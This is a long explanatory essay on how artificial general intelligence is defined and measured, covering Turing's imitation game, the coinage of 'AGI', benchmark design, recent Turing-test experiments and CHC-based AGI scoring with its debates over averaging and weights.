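# Evidence for human-level AI, and why definitions of AGI follow the tests that track it

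## What AGI and human-level intelligence mean, and how tests are used to track them

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is the usual name for an AI system with broad mental competence comparable to a human's. Unlike a chess program, which can only play chess, an AGI could work on almost any problem that a person can think through. The idea has shaped the plans of the largest AI companies and, according to Musser in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* (2026), directed trillions of dollars of investment. People disagree about what a system has to do to count as AGI. In 2026, some well-informed people look at current systems and say that AGI is already here, while others look at the same systems and say it is decades away.

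In September 2026 OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, released a model called GPT-6 Astra. Jensen Huang, head of the chip maker Nvidia, said that "AGI has arrived". OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, speaking for himself, said "I do think we're there". AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither man gave a definition, a test or a threshold. OpenAI did not officially declare that it had built AGI. In *Did AGI Arrive Yesterday?*, Bauschard (2026) interprets Brockman's launch remarks as a claim about a historical era whose beginning people might recognise only afterwards.

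Earlier statements were more specific. Huang had already told the podcaster Lex Fridman that AGI existed, and R&D World's *OpenAI says 70% to AGI* (2026) gives his working definition as an AI agent that creates a briefly viral app worth a billion dollars. Huang put the odds of 100,000 such agents building Nvidia at zero. Brockman at that time considered himself "70 to 80% there". In an October 2025 lecture, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus called large language models (programs such as ChatGPT that learn to predict the next word of a text) "deeply flawed imitators".

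Much of the disagreement about AGI would remain even if everyone agreed on what the systems can do. In November 2026 VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026) reported that AI systems had helped produce a machine-verified proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a 167-year-old conjecture about prime numbers, but that human researchers still set the agenda and supplied the initial strategies. How people judge this achievement depends on whether they care more about the difficulty of the result or the systems' independence. The researchers Musser interviewed are divided in a similar way. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google thinks AGI came when machines acquired language. Joscha Bach, of the California Institute for Machine Consciousness, thinks a truly intelligent system would not need to train on the whole internet first. Ben Goertzel, who did more than anyone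 to spread the term AGI, has used Astra and finds that it does only what he could do himself, but faster.

Forecasts have the same problem. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, a survey of new predictions about AI, Mowshowitz (2026) warns that people who give dates "are talking about different things".

### Where the terms come from

The mathematician Alan Turing faced this difficulty before AI existed. *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (Turing, 1950) starts from the question "Can machines think?" Turing refused to answer it from the common use of the word "think", because that would mean settling the question by opinion poll, which he called absurd. He replaced it with a closely related but less ambiguous question, based on a game. An interrogator, alone in a room, exchanges written messages with a man and a woman and tries to work out which is which. A machine then takes the man's part.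 The new question is whether the interrogator goes wrong as often as when a man and a woman play.

Turing thus compared the machine with what people achieve under the same rules, and did not require a perfect imitation. As KubeDojo's *The Imitation Game* notes in its history of the paper, he predicted that by the end of the century an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of identifying the machine correctly after five minutes of questions. A longer conversation or a more practised interrogator might have exposed the same machine, so even in 1950 the result depended on one author's choice of people, conditions and pass mark.

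An operational definition defines a thing by how to measure it. Later writers have often treated Turing's game as one. But Turing thought the original question, whether machines can think, was "too meaningless to deserve discussion" (quoted in *In Defense of “Artificial Intelligence”*, 2026). He offered the game as a substitute for that question, which is weaker than defining "think".

The phrase "artificial intelligence" came with a 1956 workshop at Dartmouth College, whose organisers supposed that a machine could in principle simulate every feature of intelligence. In 1970 Marvin Minsky, one of the field's founders, still predicted that machines would soon read Shakespeare, grease a car and play office politics. Researchers instead produced specialised programs such as Deep Blue, which beat Garry Kasparov at chess. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell recalls in Scientific American's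 *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?* (2024) that by the late 1990s some researchers felt their colleagues had lost sight of the original goal. They wanted a name that would return attention to it.

Two people independently coined the term "artificial general intelligence". The earliest known use is in a paper about war, *Nanotechnology and International Security* (Gubrud, 1997). Gubrud feared that self-replicating factories and automated armies would set off an arms race, and he needed a term for the machines that could run them. He defined advanced artificial general intelligence as systems that rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed, that can acquire and reason with general knowledge, and that can serve in "essentially any phase of industrial or military operations" where human intelligence would otherwise be needed. These systems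 did not have to resemble the brain or be conscious, as long as they could replace human brains in jobs such as running a mine, piloting an aircraft or planning a battle. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper, quotes this definition without the words "industrial or military", which makes it read as a more abstract statement about minds than Gubrud's.

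The second coinage was for a book title. According to Goertzel's *Who coined the term “AGI”?*, he and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book on powerful, broadly capable AI around 2002 with the working title "Real AI", which he knew would be too controversial. He asked friends for alternatives, and Shane Legg, who had once worked for him and later co-founded DeepMind, suggested "Artificial General Intelligence". (Burnell and colleagues, including Legg, date this to 2001.) Nobody involved knew of Gubrud's paper. Goertzel liked the echo of the "g factor", or general factor, a single statistical dimension that accounts for much of the correlation between people's scores on different mental tests. He had reservations about the words, since no real system is totally general and nobody has a clear idea of what intelligence means.

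The book's definition requires "a reasonable degree of self-understanding and autonomous self-control", and the ability to solve varied problems in varied contexts and learn to solve problems unknown when the system was created. A machine that ran the mine and flew the aircraft without understanding itself would meet Gubrud's standard but not the book's. The name also had early critics. Joanna Bryson, who worked in AI research at the time, told Scientific American that it was "a pejorative" because it divided the field into those who pursued the real goal and those who supposedly wasted their time, although some of the narrow work later helped advance machine intelligence.

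### What the common definition leaves open

Most people who use the term AGI today mean, roughly, a system that can do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can. That definition is clear enough for conversation, but anyone checking a particular system against it has to decide several things first.

Definitions of human-level AI differ in which people they compare the AI with. A program may translate Hungarian better than nearly every adult, because nearly all adults know no Hungarian, and still be worse than a working translator. In 2023, Google DeepMind researchers proposed a scale of AGI levels. According to Scientific American, a system reaches the "emerging" level if it only equals or somewhat outperforms an unskilled human. Burnell and colleagues want to compare systems with a demographically representative sample of adults who have at least an upper secondary education, and report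 the percentage of them that each system outperforms. Even with that sample, "human-level" could mean matching half of the adults (the median) or almost all of them (the 99th percentile).

It is harder to settle which tasks AGI must be able to do. An older proposal, often credited to the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, was that a machine should walk into a stranger's house and make a pot of coffee. Mitchell observes that robots turned out to be bad at such tasks, and that common definitions of AGI lost their connection with the physical world. They narrowed to cognitive tasks, and then to whatever a person can do at a computer with an internet connection. This made the target easier to reach, although the more familiar complaint is that people raise the standard after each success. The phrase "almost all" is also vague, because tasks have no natural units. Writing a letter is one task or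 a thousand, depending on who draws up the list. The 2023 scale did not include a list of tasks to use, or the number of them that separates a general system from a narrow one.

A system's breadth and its level of ability can also vary independently. Musser's example of a pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, while the first large language models were general but barely articulate. Current systems tend to be far above human level in some areas and far below it in others. Averaging across all areas would hide the gaps that bear on whether a system is general.

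Test results also depend on the conditions, such as how long the machine may take and whether it may look things up. Burnell and colleagues ask that people and machines get the same instructions, response format and tools. They point out that a test of memory for historical events no longer measures a system's memory if the system can search the internet. The number of attempts matters as well, because a language model can give very different answers to the same task on different runs. If a system solves a problem on half of its attempts, and the attempts are independent, it has about a 97 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in five tries (1 − 0.5⁵) and about a 3 per cent chance of succeeding all five times (0.5⁵). Its makers and its critics could each choose a different figure to report, and both figures would be accurate.

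"Human-level" has a fixed meaning only if the writer states which people the system equals and on which tasks.

### How an ability becomes a pass mark

The driving test shows how such choices enter a measurement. Safe driving is a construct, a property that people can't observe directly and have to infer from performance. Before anyone can write a test, someone has to decide what safe driving includes. It clearly includes control of the car, probably patience with cyclists, and perhaps the judgment not to drive when tired.

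Next, that ability has to be turned into a set of tasks. A British candidate drives for about forty minutes near the test centre, in that day's weather. The drive will rarely include snow or a child running into the road, so the examiner judges a small and convenient sample of driving. The examiner scores it by counting faults, and someone also had to decide which kinds of hesitation are minor faults and which are serious. The last step is to set a threshold. Candidates pass with up to fifteen minor faults and no serious or dangerous ones. Driving ability doesn't change abruptly at the sixteenth fault, so the authorities set the limit according to how many bad drivers they will tolerate on the road and how many good ones they are willing to turn away.

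AI researchers go through the same steps. They compare AI systems using a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which corresponds to the route and marking sheet of the driving test. To judge whether a score is good by human standards, they need a human baseline, the scores of a stated group of people on the same tasks under stated conditions. For the driving test, that would mean sending a few hundred ordinary licence holders round the route, and some of them might fail.

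A model's test score also depends, sometimes heavily, on its harness, the software that gives it tools and memory and passes it the task. ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark in which a system must explore unfamiliar environments and infer their goals without instructions. According to AGI Society, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent on it in the standard harness and 99.9 per cent in one that preserved its reasoning state between requests. Burnell and colleagues favour testing the model and harness together, because that is what people will use. They concede that, awkwardly, the same model then counts as more intelligent in better software, as if a person became more intelligent by picking up a calculator.

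Even when everyone agrees on the harness, saturation and contamination can make scores hard to interpret. A benchmark is saturated when the best systems score so close to the maximum that it no longer separates them. OpenAI reports 97.6 per cent for Astra on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of very hard mathematics problems, which leaves later models only 2.4 points of possible improvement. Contamination is the presence of test items, or close copies of them, in a system's training data. The system is then like a learner driver who has practised the exact test route. This can happen because developers train models on much of the public internet, and many good benchmarks are public. The standard remedy is to keep the test items private.

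Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures what people say it measures. A researcher could check the construct validity of the driving test by comparing the later accident records of candidates who narrowly passed and narrowly failed. Validity is harder to establish for AI systems, because most tests for people rely on abilities that human candidates share. An examiner who watches a candidate handle a roundabout can assume that the candidate will also recognise a dog in the road, because everyone the examiner has known could do so. Mitchell argues that a machine with a given score on the bar exam, or on another test designed for humans, will not necessarily be able to do what a person with that score could do. A pass mark that works well for people may therefore be much less informative about a machine, even when nobody has cheated and the score is correct.

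These choices have led to five positions on AGI. Some philosophers and scientists hold that current language models already have enough breadth and depth to count, by the standard that people apply to one another. Salvaggio (2026), in *The Illusion of AGI, or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought*, summarises this view from a comment in *Nature* and rejects it. Burnell and colleagues would instead compare a system with people across the full range of human mental abilities, and treat a marked weakness in any one of them as a sign that it lacks human generality. ARC Prize, the organisation behind ARC-AGI-3, looks for efficiency in acquiring new skills, so having many existing skills is not enough. OpenAI's charter defines AGI in economic terms, as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Hanna and Bender (2025), in *The Myth of AGI*, object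 to AGI as a goal because they think the term has no precise meaning and mainly serves the interests of the people who promise to build it.

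## The case that human-level AI has already arrived

In *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, a Comment in *Nature*, Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) define general intelligence and argue that current large language models already have it. The Comment appeared seven months before Huang and Brockman announced that AGI had arrived. The four work in philosophy, machine learning, linguistics and cognitive science. They reached this position after a year of discussion, writes Erika Johnson for the University of California San Diego. They reinterpret existing results rather than report a new experiment, so their conclusion depends on whether their account of general intelligence is sound.

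### What general intelligence requires

The argument starts from the assumption that humans have general intelligence. Some people deny that anything has it, and Chen and colleagues consider this view coherent but too remote from most discussion of AI to pursue. They think Turing would have shared their assumption. Commenting on Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, an online discussion of the Comment, the philosopher Kenny Easwaran is less sure, because Turing's paper hardly uses the word "intelligence" outside its title. The assumption gives Chen and colleagues a way to test definitions, because if humans have general intelligence, a definition that most humans fail must be wrong.

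In the usual definition of AGI, "a human" can mean one person or humanity as a whole, and the definition fails this test on the second reading. Humanity can prove theorems, interpret at the United Nations and diagnose rare diseases, but hardly anyone can do even two of these. To match humanity, a machine would have to do what no individual has ever done, although individual people are the only examples of general intelligence that everyone in the dispute accepts.

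Chen and colleagues therefore drop several common requirements. An AGI does not have to be perfect, because experts make mistakes even in their own fields. It does not have to be universal, because no person has mastered every task, and no one can control eight arms independently as an octopus can. It also does not have to exceed human ability. An AI that did would be a superintelligence, which people often confuse with AGI.

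Chen and colleagues also say that an AGI does not have to resemble a human. This claim needs separate support, because every human would meet a requirement to resemble one. They argue that people would call an alien intelligent even if it communicated only by radio, and that the physicist Stephen Hawking was no less intelligent for interacting with the world almost entirely through text and synthesized speech. Daniel Story, another commenter on Daily Nous, pointed out that the Comment defines AGI in terms of what humans can do, but then dismisses the demand for bodily skills as a bias in favour of humans. The alien might well be intelligent without being able to do almost everything a human can. Chen and colleagues could avoid this problem by insisting on the word "cognitive", but then someone would have to decide whether packing a suitcase is a cognitive task.

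The remaining criteria are breadth and depth. Breadth means having abilities in several domains, such as mathematics, language, science, practical reasoning and creative work. Depth means performing well in those domains rather than superficially. The authors do not say how much of either is enough. They accept that "any exact threshold is inevitably arbitrary" and rely on clear cases. Humans have general intelligence, and a pocket calculator does not, however good it is at arithmetic. Many useful concepts work like this. Nobody can say how many trees make a forest, but people agree that the Amazon is one and a row of street trees is not.

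Clear cases settle a dispute when the new case closely resembles one of them. A language model covers more subjects than any person, but it can fail at things no competent adult would get wrong. According to *Turing cycles* (2026), a short reply to the Comment, human-level intelligence is a "complicated grab bag of abilities", so the answer to the Comment's title is yes in one sense and no in another. Chen and colleagues could accept most of this, since people's abilities are uneven too, and a mathematician who cannot cook is still considered intelligent. But their argument then depends on machines being uneven in the same way as people, only more so. If machines are uneven in a different way, the comparison with people is much less helpful.

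### Three levels of evidence

Chen and colleagues sort the evidence into three increasingly demanding levels, which Johnson summarises, rather than looking for a single decisive test. The Turing-test level requires basic literacy and adequate conversation. The expert level requires gold-medal performance at olympiads (international competitions for school pupils), the ability to solve PhD-level problems in several fields, and competent creative and practical reasoning. The superhuman level requires revolutionary scientific breakthroughs. Chen and colleagues believe that the leading models have reached the first two levels, and they do not require the third because very few humans reach it.

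Most people credit their neighbours with general intelligence after a few conversations, without requiring a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Each country sends no more than its six best pupils to the Olympiad, and about one contestant in twelve wins gold.

The argument from performance to intelligence relies on inference to the best explanation, in which evidence supports whichever hypothesis would best account for it. A teacher reasons this way when she sets a pupil varied problems and judges from the answers whether the pupil understands fractions. When Deep Blue beat Kasparov, its skill at chess was enough to explain the victory without supposing that it had general intelligence. But if a system holds conversations, solves olympiad problems and plans holidays, a sceptic needs a separate explanation for each success, and a single general ability begins to look simpler.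 The inference therefore becomes stronger as the tasks become more varied. The philosopher Tim Maudlin objected on Daily Nous that it should also take into account how engineers built the system, so that the same behaviour can be good evidence of intelligence in a person and poor evidence in a machine.

### The San Diego Turing test

The best-known evidence for the Turing-test level comes from an experiment at the authors' own university. Jones and Bergen (2026), in *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, had first released their results in March 2025. (Benjamin Bergen is a different person from Leon Bergen, who co-wrote the Comment.)

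In each game, an interrogator held two text conversations side by side, one with a person and one with a machine. The person and the machine both tried to convince the interrogator that they were human. After at most five minutes, the interrogator had to say which was the person. Jones and Bergen recruited 126 psychology students and 158 people from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. Each participant played eight rounds, four as the interrogator and four as the person being questioned. This gave 1,023 games, with a median length of eight messages.

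The language models received one of two prompts, or sets of written instructions. The basic prompt told the model that it was in a Turing test and had to convince the interrogator that it was human, and gave background such as recent news. The persona prompt also told the model to act like an introverted young person who knew internet culture and used slang. Jones and Bergen chose this persona after trying five prompts and seven models.

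The table shows the percentage of games in which the interrogator picked the machine as the human. If interrogators could not tell the machine from the human, the figure would be about 50%.

| System | Students | Prolific participants | Both groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 69 | 76 | 73 |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B with persona | 45 | 65 | 56 |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B, basic prompt | 26 | 47 | 38 |
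| GPT-4.5, basic prompt | 28 | 42 | 36 |
| ELIZA | 18 | 27 | 23 |
| GPT-4o, basic prompt | 17 | 25 | 21 |

With the persona, OpenAI's GPT-4.5 more than passed, as interrogators picked it over the real person in 73 per cent of games. That result is easier to trust than a score near 50 per cent, which could also come from bored participants guessing. Jones and Bergen checked for guessing by including ELIZA, a simple rule-based chatbot from the 1960s, and interrogators correctly rejected it in more than three games out of four.

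Without the persona, GPT-4.5 did not do significantly better than ELIZA in either group. Jones and Bergen reply that every program needs some instructions, and that a language model without any would admit to being an AI. This dependence on the prompt is less of a problem for Chen and colleagues, because their Turing-test level requires only adequate conversation. A model that admits to being an AI loses the game but may still be conversing adequately.

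The 73 per cent figure is harder to use as evidence of intelligence. Interrogators made small talk in 61 per cent of games and tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12 per cent. They most often justified their verdicts by citing the witness's writing style. Verdicts tended to be accurate when the interrogator noticed that a witness did not know something, because a convincing machine has to hide much of what it knows. Jones and Bergen conclude that the test measures how well a witness fits the interrogator's idea of a human being. That explains how a machine can seem human more often than real people do, and it means that results may change as people learn what to expect from machines.

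### Attempts to repeat the result

Because five minutes gives interrogators little time to expose a machine, Jones and Bergen repeated the experiment with 205 new participants and fifteen-minute conversations. OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5 by then, so they gave the persona to GPT-5 instead. Interrogators picked GPT-5 over the real person in 59 per cent of its 150 games, LLaMa in 56 per cent and ELIZA in 17 per cent. Both language models passed, as in the first experiment, although GPT-5's advantage over real people was only marginally significant. The model and the length of the game had both changed, so it is unclear which change reduced the margin.

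Temtsin, Kaber and colleagues (2025) at the University of Canterbury in New Zealand obtained nearly the opposite result in *A Rigorous Turing Test*. They set no time limit, and in 37 games only one participant mistook GPT-4-Turbo for the human. They also ran 37 games in which a man imitated a woman, because Turing used that game as his benchmark and never mentioned a pass mark of 50 per cent. They suspect that time pressure explains the earlier passes, but the choice of model could explain the difference just as well. GPT-4-Turbo is older than any language model in the San Diego experiment, where GPT-4o with the basic prompt also lost about four games in five. The Canterbury result shows that a 2023 model fails without a time limit, but not how a newer one would do.

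Segersven and Henttonen (2026), in *Cultural Competence in Context*, tested ChatGPT 5.2 in Finnish, also without a time limit. They preregistered a prediction that it would fail, because models have far less Finnish than English to learn from and everyday spoken Finnish differs markedly from the formal language. They also asked the model to write its own persona prompt, which partly answers the objection that a pass is owed as much to whoever wrote the prompt as to the machine. In May 2026, 36 judges each put at least three questions to a person and to the model, in games that lasted between 30 and 100 minutes. Seventeen judges correctly identified the human, 16 chose the model and three could not decide.

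The judges did worst when they relied on language. In 23 of the 178 exchanges, a judge took colloquial Finnish as a sign of a human writer, and this was right only twice and wrong 15 times. But the experiment was small, and 17 correct answers out of 33 would be unsurprising even if judges could spot the model about six times in ten. The experimenters also removed a possible clue by telling the model how long the human's answer was, so that it could write one of similar length. Even so, the evidence that models can hold an adequate conversation is better than when the Comment appeared, because a different team has now obtained a pass in another language, with another prompt and much longer games.

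Segersven and Henttonen think a Turing test shows whether a system can pass as a member of a particular community, and they do not treat the result as a verdict on intelligence. They think the same model may pass in one community and fail in another. In an earlier test among rock climbers, a language model knew the slang and the facts but could not talk convincingly about fear.

Imitating a particular person in front of people who know them is harder still. In *Who are you?*, Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues (2026) gave a language model access to ten years of one author's private messages. The author's friends and colleagues preferred the model to another friend's impersonation in 7 of 10 rounds, but preferred the real author to the model in 13 of 20. With so few rounds, both results could be due to chance.

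### Expert-level evidence since 2023

Claims that AGI has arrived, at least in part, are older than most of this evidence. In 2023 Sébastien Bubeck and colleagues at Microsoft published a paper on OpenAI's GPT-4, cautiously titled "Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence". *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) credits them with making explicit the claim that large language models have a form of general intelligence. Their evidence was that GPT-4 could solve novel problems in mathematics, coding, medicine and law.

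Later that year, Agüera y Arcas and his fellow computer scientist Peter Norvig were less cautious in Noema's *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here*. They compared the language models of the time with the 1945 computer ENIAC. ENIAC was slow, unreliable and hard to use, but historians now regard it as the first general-purpose electronic computer because, unlike earlier machines, it could be programmed for any kind of calculation. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig argued that the models of 2023 were likewise already general, though later ones would improve on them. Stephen Downes, who writes about learning and technology, thought the essay had merit but answered only one good objection, doubt about how to measure AGI. He agreed that better tests were needed.

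The ENIAC comparison works only if generality is enough. A system could attempt every task, do most badly, and still be general in the way ENIAC was. Chen and colleagues also require depth, so their argument depends much more on expert-level performance than Agüera y Arcas and Norvig's did.

Since February 2026 this evidence has grown most clearly in mathematics. In September, GPT-6 Astra came close to full marks on FrontierMath Tier 4, which is far harder than a school olympiad. OpenAI reported this score for its own product, though the problems have fixed answers. In November, VentureBeat reported a machine-verified proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Machine verification means that a separate program has checked that every step follows from the axioms, so nobody has to trust the system that wrote the proof. Mathematicians still have to confirm that the statement in the program's formal language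 is the Riemann hypothesis. Because human researchers directed the work, the proof is good evidence of what people and machines can do together, but weaker evidence that a machine can reach the superhuman level alone.

Mathematics is also unusually easy to check. A discovery in biology must be confirmed by repeating the experiment in another laboratory, and practical judgment has no equivalent of a proof checker. The new results add a great deal of depth in mathematics, but they are weak evidence that the same systems are competent in the practical and creative work that the expert level also includes.

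Someone who thinks AGI is here can answer that critics will always want more, and *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) sets out this argument. If a system already does most of what an educated adult is paid to do, it seems unreasonable to also require an adult's kind of long-term memory or the ability to solve artificial puzzles, since no system could then qualify in the near future, however useful it was. The paper grants that the argument has force, but treats it as a reason to choose one definition over another, which leaves open whether the system meets the stricter definitions.

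Chen and colleagues base their choice on the principle that a fair definition must not exclude ordinary people. This is a good reason not to require perfection or universality, but requiring long-term memory would exclude hardly anyone, since nearly every adult can remember last week. To reject that requirement, they have to show, with the kind of argument they used about the body, that humans merely happen to have such a memory and that intelligence can do without it.

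## The case for matching the full range of human mental abilities

Some AI researchers make long-term memory a condition of AGI, along with every other main human mental ability. They don't consider a system general if it has a severe gap in any one of these abilities, however well it does in the others. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) develops this view in the most detail. It defines an AGI as a system that at least matches a well-educated adult in both the range of its mental abilities (versatility) and its skill at each of them (proficiency). The paper's 33 authors include Marcus, the critic of language models, and Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of the neural networks those models use.

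Like Chen and colleagues, Hendrycks and colleagues compare the machine with one person rather than with humanity, and they leave out physical skills. But Chen and colleagues accept a system with uneven abilities if it has enough breadth and depth, whereas Hendrycks and colleagues look first for missing abilities.

### A theory built on differences between people

To find out what is missing, Hendrycks and colleagues took a list of human abilities from Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC) theory. The theory grew out of more than a century of factor analysis, a statistical method for finding a few underlying dimensions that would reproduce the correlations among many test scores. For example, people who do well on one vocabulary test tend to do well on another, and people who can quickly rotate shapes in their heads tend to be good at mazes. Factor analysis might reproduce these correlations with one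 dimension for the verbal tests and one for the spatial tests. The method only groups the tests, so a psychologist still has to decide what ability each group measures.

In CHC theory, mental abilities form three levels. The bottom level contains more than eighty narrow abilities, such as associative memory. The middle level contains broad abilities, such as fluid reasoning and visual processing. The psychologist Kevin McGrew, who also co-wrote the AGI definition, lists 16 broad abilities, according to *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026). The top level is the general factor, which spans all the others. Almost all the major intelligence tests that psychologists give to individuals now follow the theory, explicitly or implicitly.

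Hendrycks and colleagues dropped smell, touch and bodily movement from the list. They also split McGrew's single entry for storing new memories and retrieving old ones into two. That left them with ten abilities, each worth 10 per cent of an "AGI score" on which 100 per cent means AGI.

### How a system earns its points

Hendrycks and colleagues describe tasks instead of fixing a benchmark, so anyone can grade a system on them with the best tests available at the time. Common sense, for example, is worth two points out of 100. To earn them, a system must score above 85 per cent on a set of questions about everyday physical situations and above 80 per cent on a set about everyday morality, with internet search switched off and no partial credit. For science, the grader uses Advanced Placement exams, which American pupils take for university credit. Top marks in one of physics, chemistry and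 biology earn one point, and top marks in two of them earn the full two points. A mark of four out of six on the essay section of a graduate admissions test earns all three writing points. One test of popular culture is to play the opening of "White Christmas" and ask which word comes next.

Some of these judgments are loose, and Hendrycks and colleagues expect graders' scores to differ somewhat. They also want graders to rephrase questions in case a system has memorised the answers. They published the following scores, out of ten for each ability.

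| Ability | What it covers | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Common sense, science, history, culture | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | From recognising letters to writing essays | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | From arithmetic to calculus | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Solving new problems without a learned routine | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Holding and manipulating text, sounds and images | 2 | 4 |
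| Long-term memory storage | Keeping what was learned from recent experience | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | Recalling knowledge fluently and accurately | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Understanding and producing images and video | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Speech, rhythm and music | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Doing simple mental tasks quickly | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | | **27** | **57** |

GPT-4 came out in 2023 and GPT-5 in August 2025, so these results are old for this field. In August 2026 the project page of Hendrycks and colleagues still listed no other models. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #66* announced a dashboard that also tracks progress towards AGI, but its leaderboards rank models by their average score on a set of benchmarks, which can hide a gap in a model's abilities.

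Each ability is limited to ten points, and GPT-5 already has full marks for mathematics, so a later model that helps to prove the Riemann hypothesis scores no higher there. The strongest new evidence for the view that AGI is here therefore barely changes the overall score.

Researchers call this uneven pattern a jagged profile. Hendrycks and colleagues think users often miss the weak points because a system's strengths can compensate for them, which they call "capability contortions". A model that can't store memories can reread a whole project's files at the start of every session, and one that recalls facts unreliably can search for them. Either method may work for an afternoon, but rereading takes a lot of computation and fails when a task depends on weeks of accumulated experience.

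How far away AGI is depends on which of these gaps are hard to close. Khoja and Hiscott (2025), in *AGI's Last Bottlenecks*, expect ordinary engineering to close nearly all of them. The exception is memory storage, which they think needs a breakthrough about as large as the first reasoning models of 2024. Khoja, a co-author of the definition, gave a 50 per cent chance that a company would release a model scoring above 95 per cent by the end of 2028, and 80 per cent by the end of 2030. A system missing any one of the ten abilities could not reach that score, because each ability is worth ten points.

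A score of 100 per cent is also more than most people would get. Hendrycks and colleagues concede that it means mastering everything they test, which is a higher bar than a university degree. Many graduates can't do calculus. Chen and colleagues hold that a definition must not exclude ordinary people, and by that principle full marks are too much to require. But this doesn't excuse a system that scores zero in one ability, because an ordinary graduate would lose a few points in many abilities rather than all ten in one.

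### What a zero should cost

As percentages, GPT-5's ten scores are 90, 100, 100, 70, 40, 0, 40, 40, 60 and 30, and their ordinary mean is 57. Excluding the zero, which is for long-term memory storage, raises the mean to 63.3, so the complete absence of that ability lowers GPT-5's mean by about six points. It has a much larger effect on the geometric mean, which is the tenth root of the product of the ten scores and is therefore zero if any score is zero.

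The ordinary mean suits abilities that can compensate for one another, while the geometric mean suits abilities that depend on one another. Khoja and Hiscott write that a system is arguably "only as strong as its weakest link", which fits the ordinary mean badly. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that a system could score 90 per cent and still have a form of amnesia, so they recommend publishing the whole profile with the total. The choice of mean greatly affects claims that a system is halfway to AGI, but it doesn't change what counts as AGI under their definition, because a system reaches 100 per cent only with full marks in everything.

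Human amnesia doesn't settle which mean is right. After brain surgery in 1953, Henry Molaison could form almost no new lasting memories, yet he still scored above average on an intelligence test. He had learned a great deal before the operation, as a language model does before its release. His case supports the claim that intelligence can survive without memory storage. But he also needed care for the rest of his life and could not have learned a new profession, so he no longer had the versatility of a well-educated adult. Whether a lack of memory storage rules out AGI depends on whether AGI requires the intelligence Molaison kept or the versatility that Hendrycks and colleagues define.

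Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, argues that general intelligence requires adequate ability in every essential area, and proposes a measure that doesn't depend on choosing one mean. It uses a family of means with an adjustable exponent *p*. For ten scores s₁ to s₁₀, the formula is

M(p) = [(s₁ᵖ + s₂ᵖ + … + s₁₀ᵖ) / 10]^(1/p)

With *p* = 1 this is the ordinary mean. As *p* falls, low scores pull the result down more strongly. At *p* = 0, where the formula itself breaks down, the geometric mean takes its place, and for very large negative values the result approaches the lowest of the ten scores. Fourati calculates the mean for values of *p* from −1 to 1 and averages the results, which amounts to measuring the area under a curve. On this measure GPT-4 scores 7 per cent and GPT-5 scores 24. (Fourati starts from a total of 58 for GPT-5, one point more than in the table.)

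A true zero would make every mean with *p* at or below zero equal zero, so Fourati replaces it with a tiny positive number, which he describes as the smallest competence a test could detect. His results fit a floor of one millionth of full marks, which gives GPT-5 a geometric mean of 16 rather than 0. But a memory test with a hundred questions can't detect anything below one per cent. Raising the floor to one per cent increases the geometric mean of the same GPT-5 scores to about 39 and Fourati's overall measure to about 36.

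The result also depends on how the abilities are divided, and is only as reliable as those divisions. If storing and retrieving memories count as one ability, as in McGrew's list, GPT-5 scores 20 per cent on it, the zero disappears, and the geometric mean of the resulting nine scores is about 54. Finer divisions have the opposite effect. When Fourati applies the geometric mean to the parts of each ability, on-the-spot reasoning falls from 70 to 19 because GPT-5 scored zero on one of the five parts, inferring a hidden sorting rule from feedback.

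Fourati supports the figure of 24 per cent by pointing out that versions of GPT-5 scored about 10 and 18 per cent on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning on unfamiliar puzzles. This is weak evidence, because percentages on two tests have no common scale. Slightly easier puzzles would have changed how closely the figures match without any change in GPT-5. His case for giving more weight to weak abilities is stronger than his case for the exact figure. For an imaginary successor to GPT-5, he raises memory storage from 0 to 30 per cent, which adds only three points to the ordinary mean but lifts the geometric mean from 0 to 54. If the abilities do depend on one another, most of the available progress would come from improving the weakest.

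Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, objects to the equal weights instead. He argues that speed and memory should not count equally, because a slow system can still learn and reason over time, whereas a fast one that retains nothing can't build on its experience. He proposes basing the weights mostly on how strongly each ability correlates with the general factor in people, and partly on which abilities the others depend on. His example gives 14 per cent to reasoning, 13 each to knowledge and mathematics, 12 each to working memory and to reading and writing, 8 each to vision and hearing, 7 each to memory storage and retrieval, and 6 to speed.

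These weights raise GPT-5's score from 57 to about 64. Reynolds wanted to stop a system without lasting memory from looking too general, but his example gives memory storage less weight than before, partly because he splits the weight of one CHC ability between storage and retrieval. He presents the numbers as illustrative, and other weights could reverse the effect. Still, the example shows that unequal weights alone don't solve the problem, because a zero on one ability can lower a weighted sum by no more than that ability's weight.

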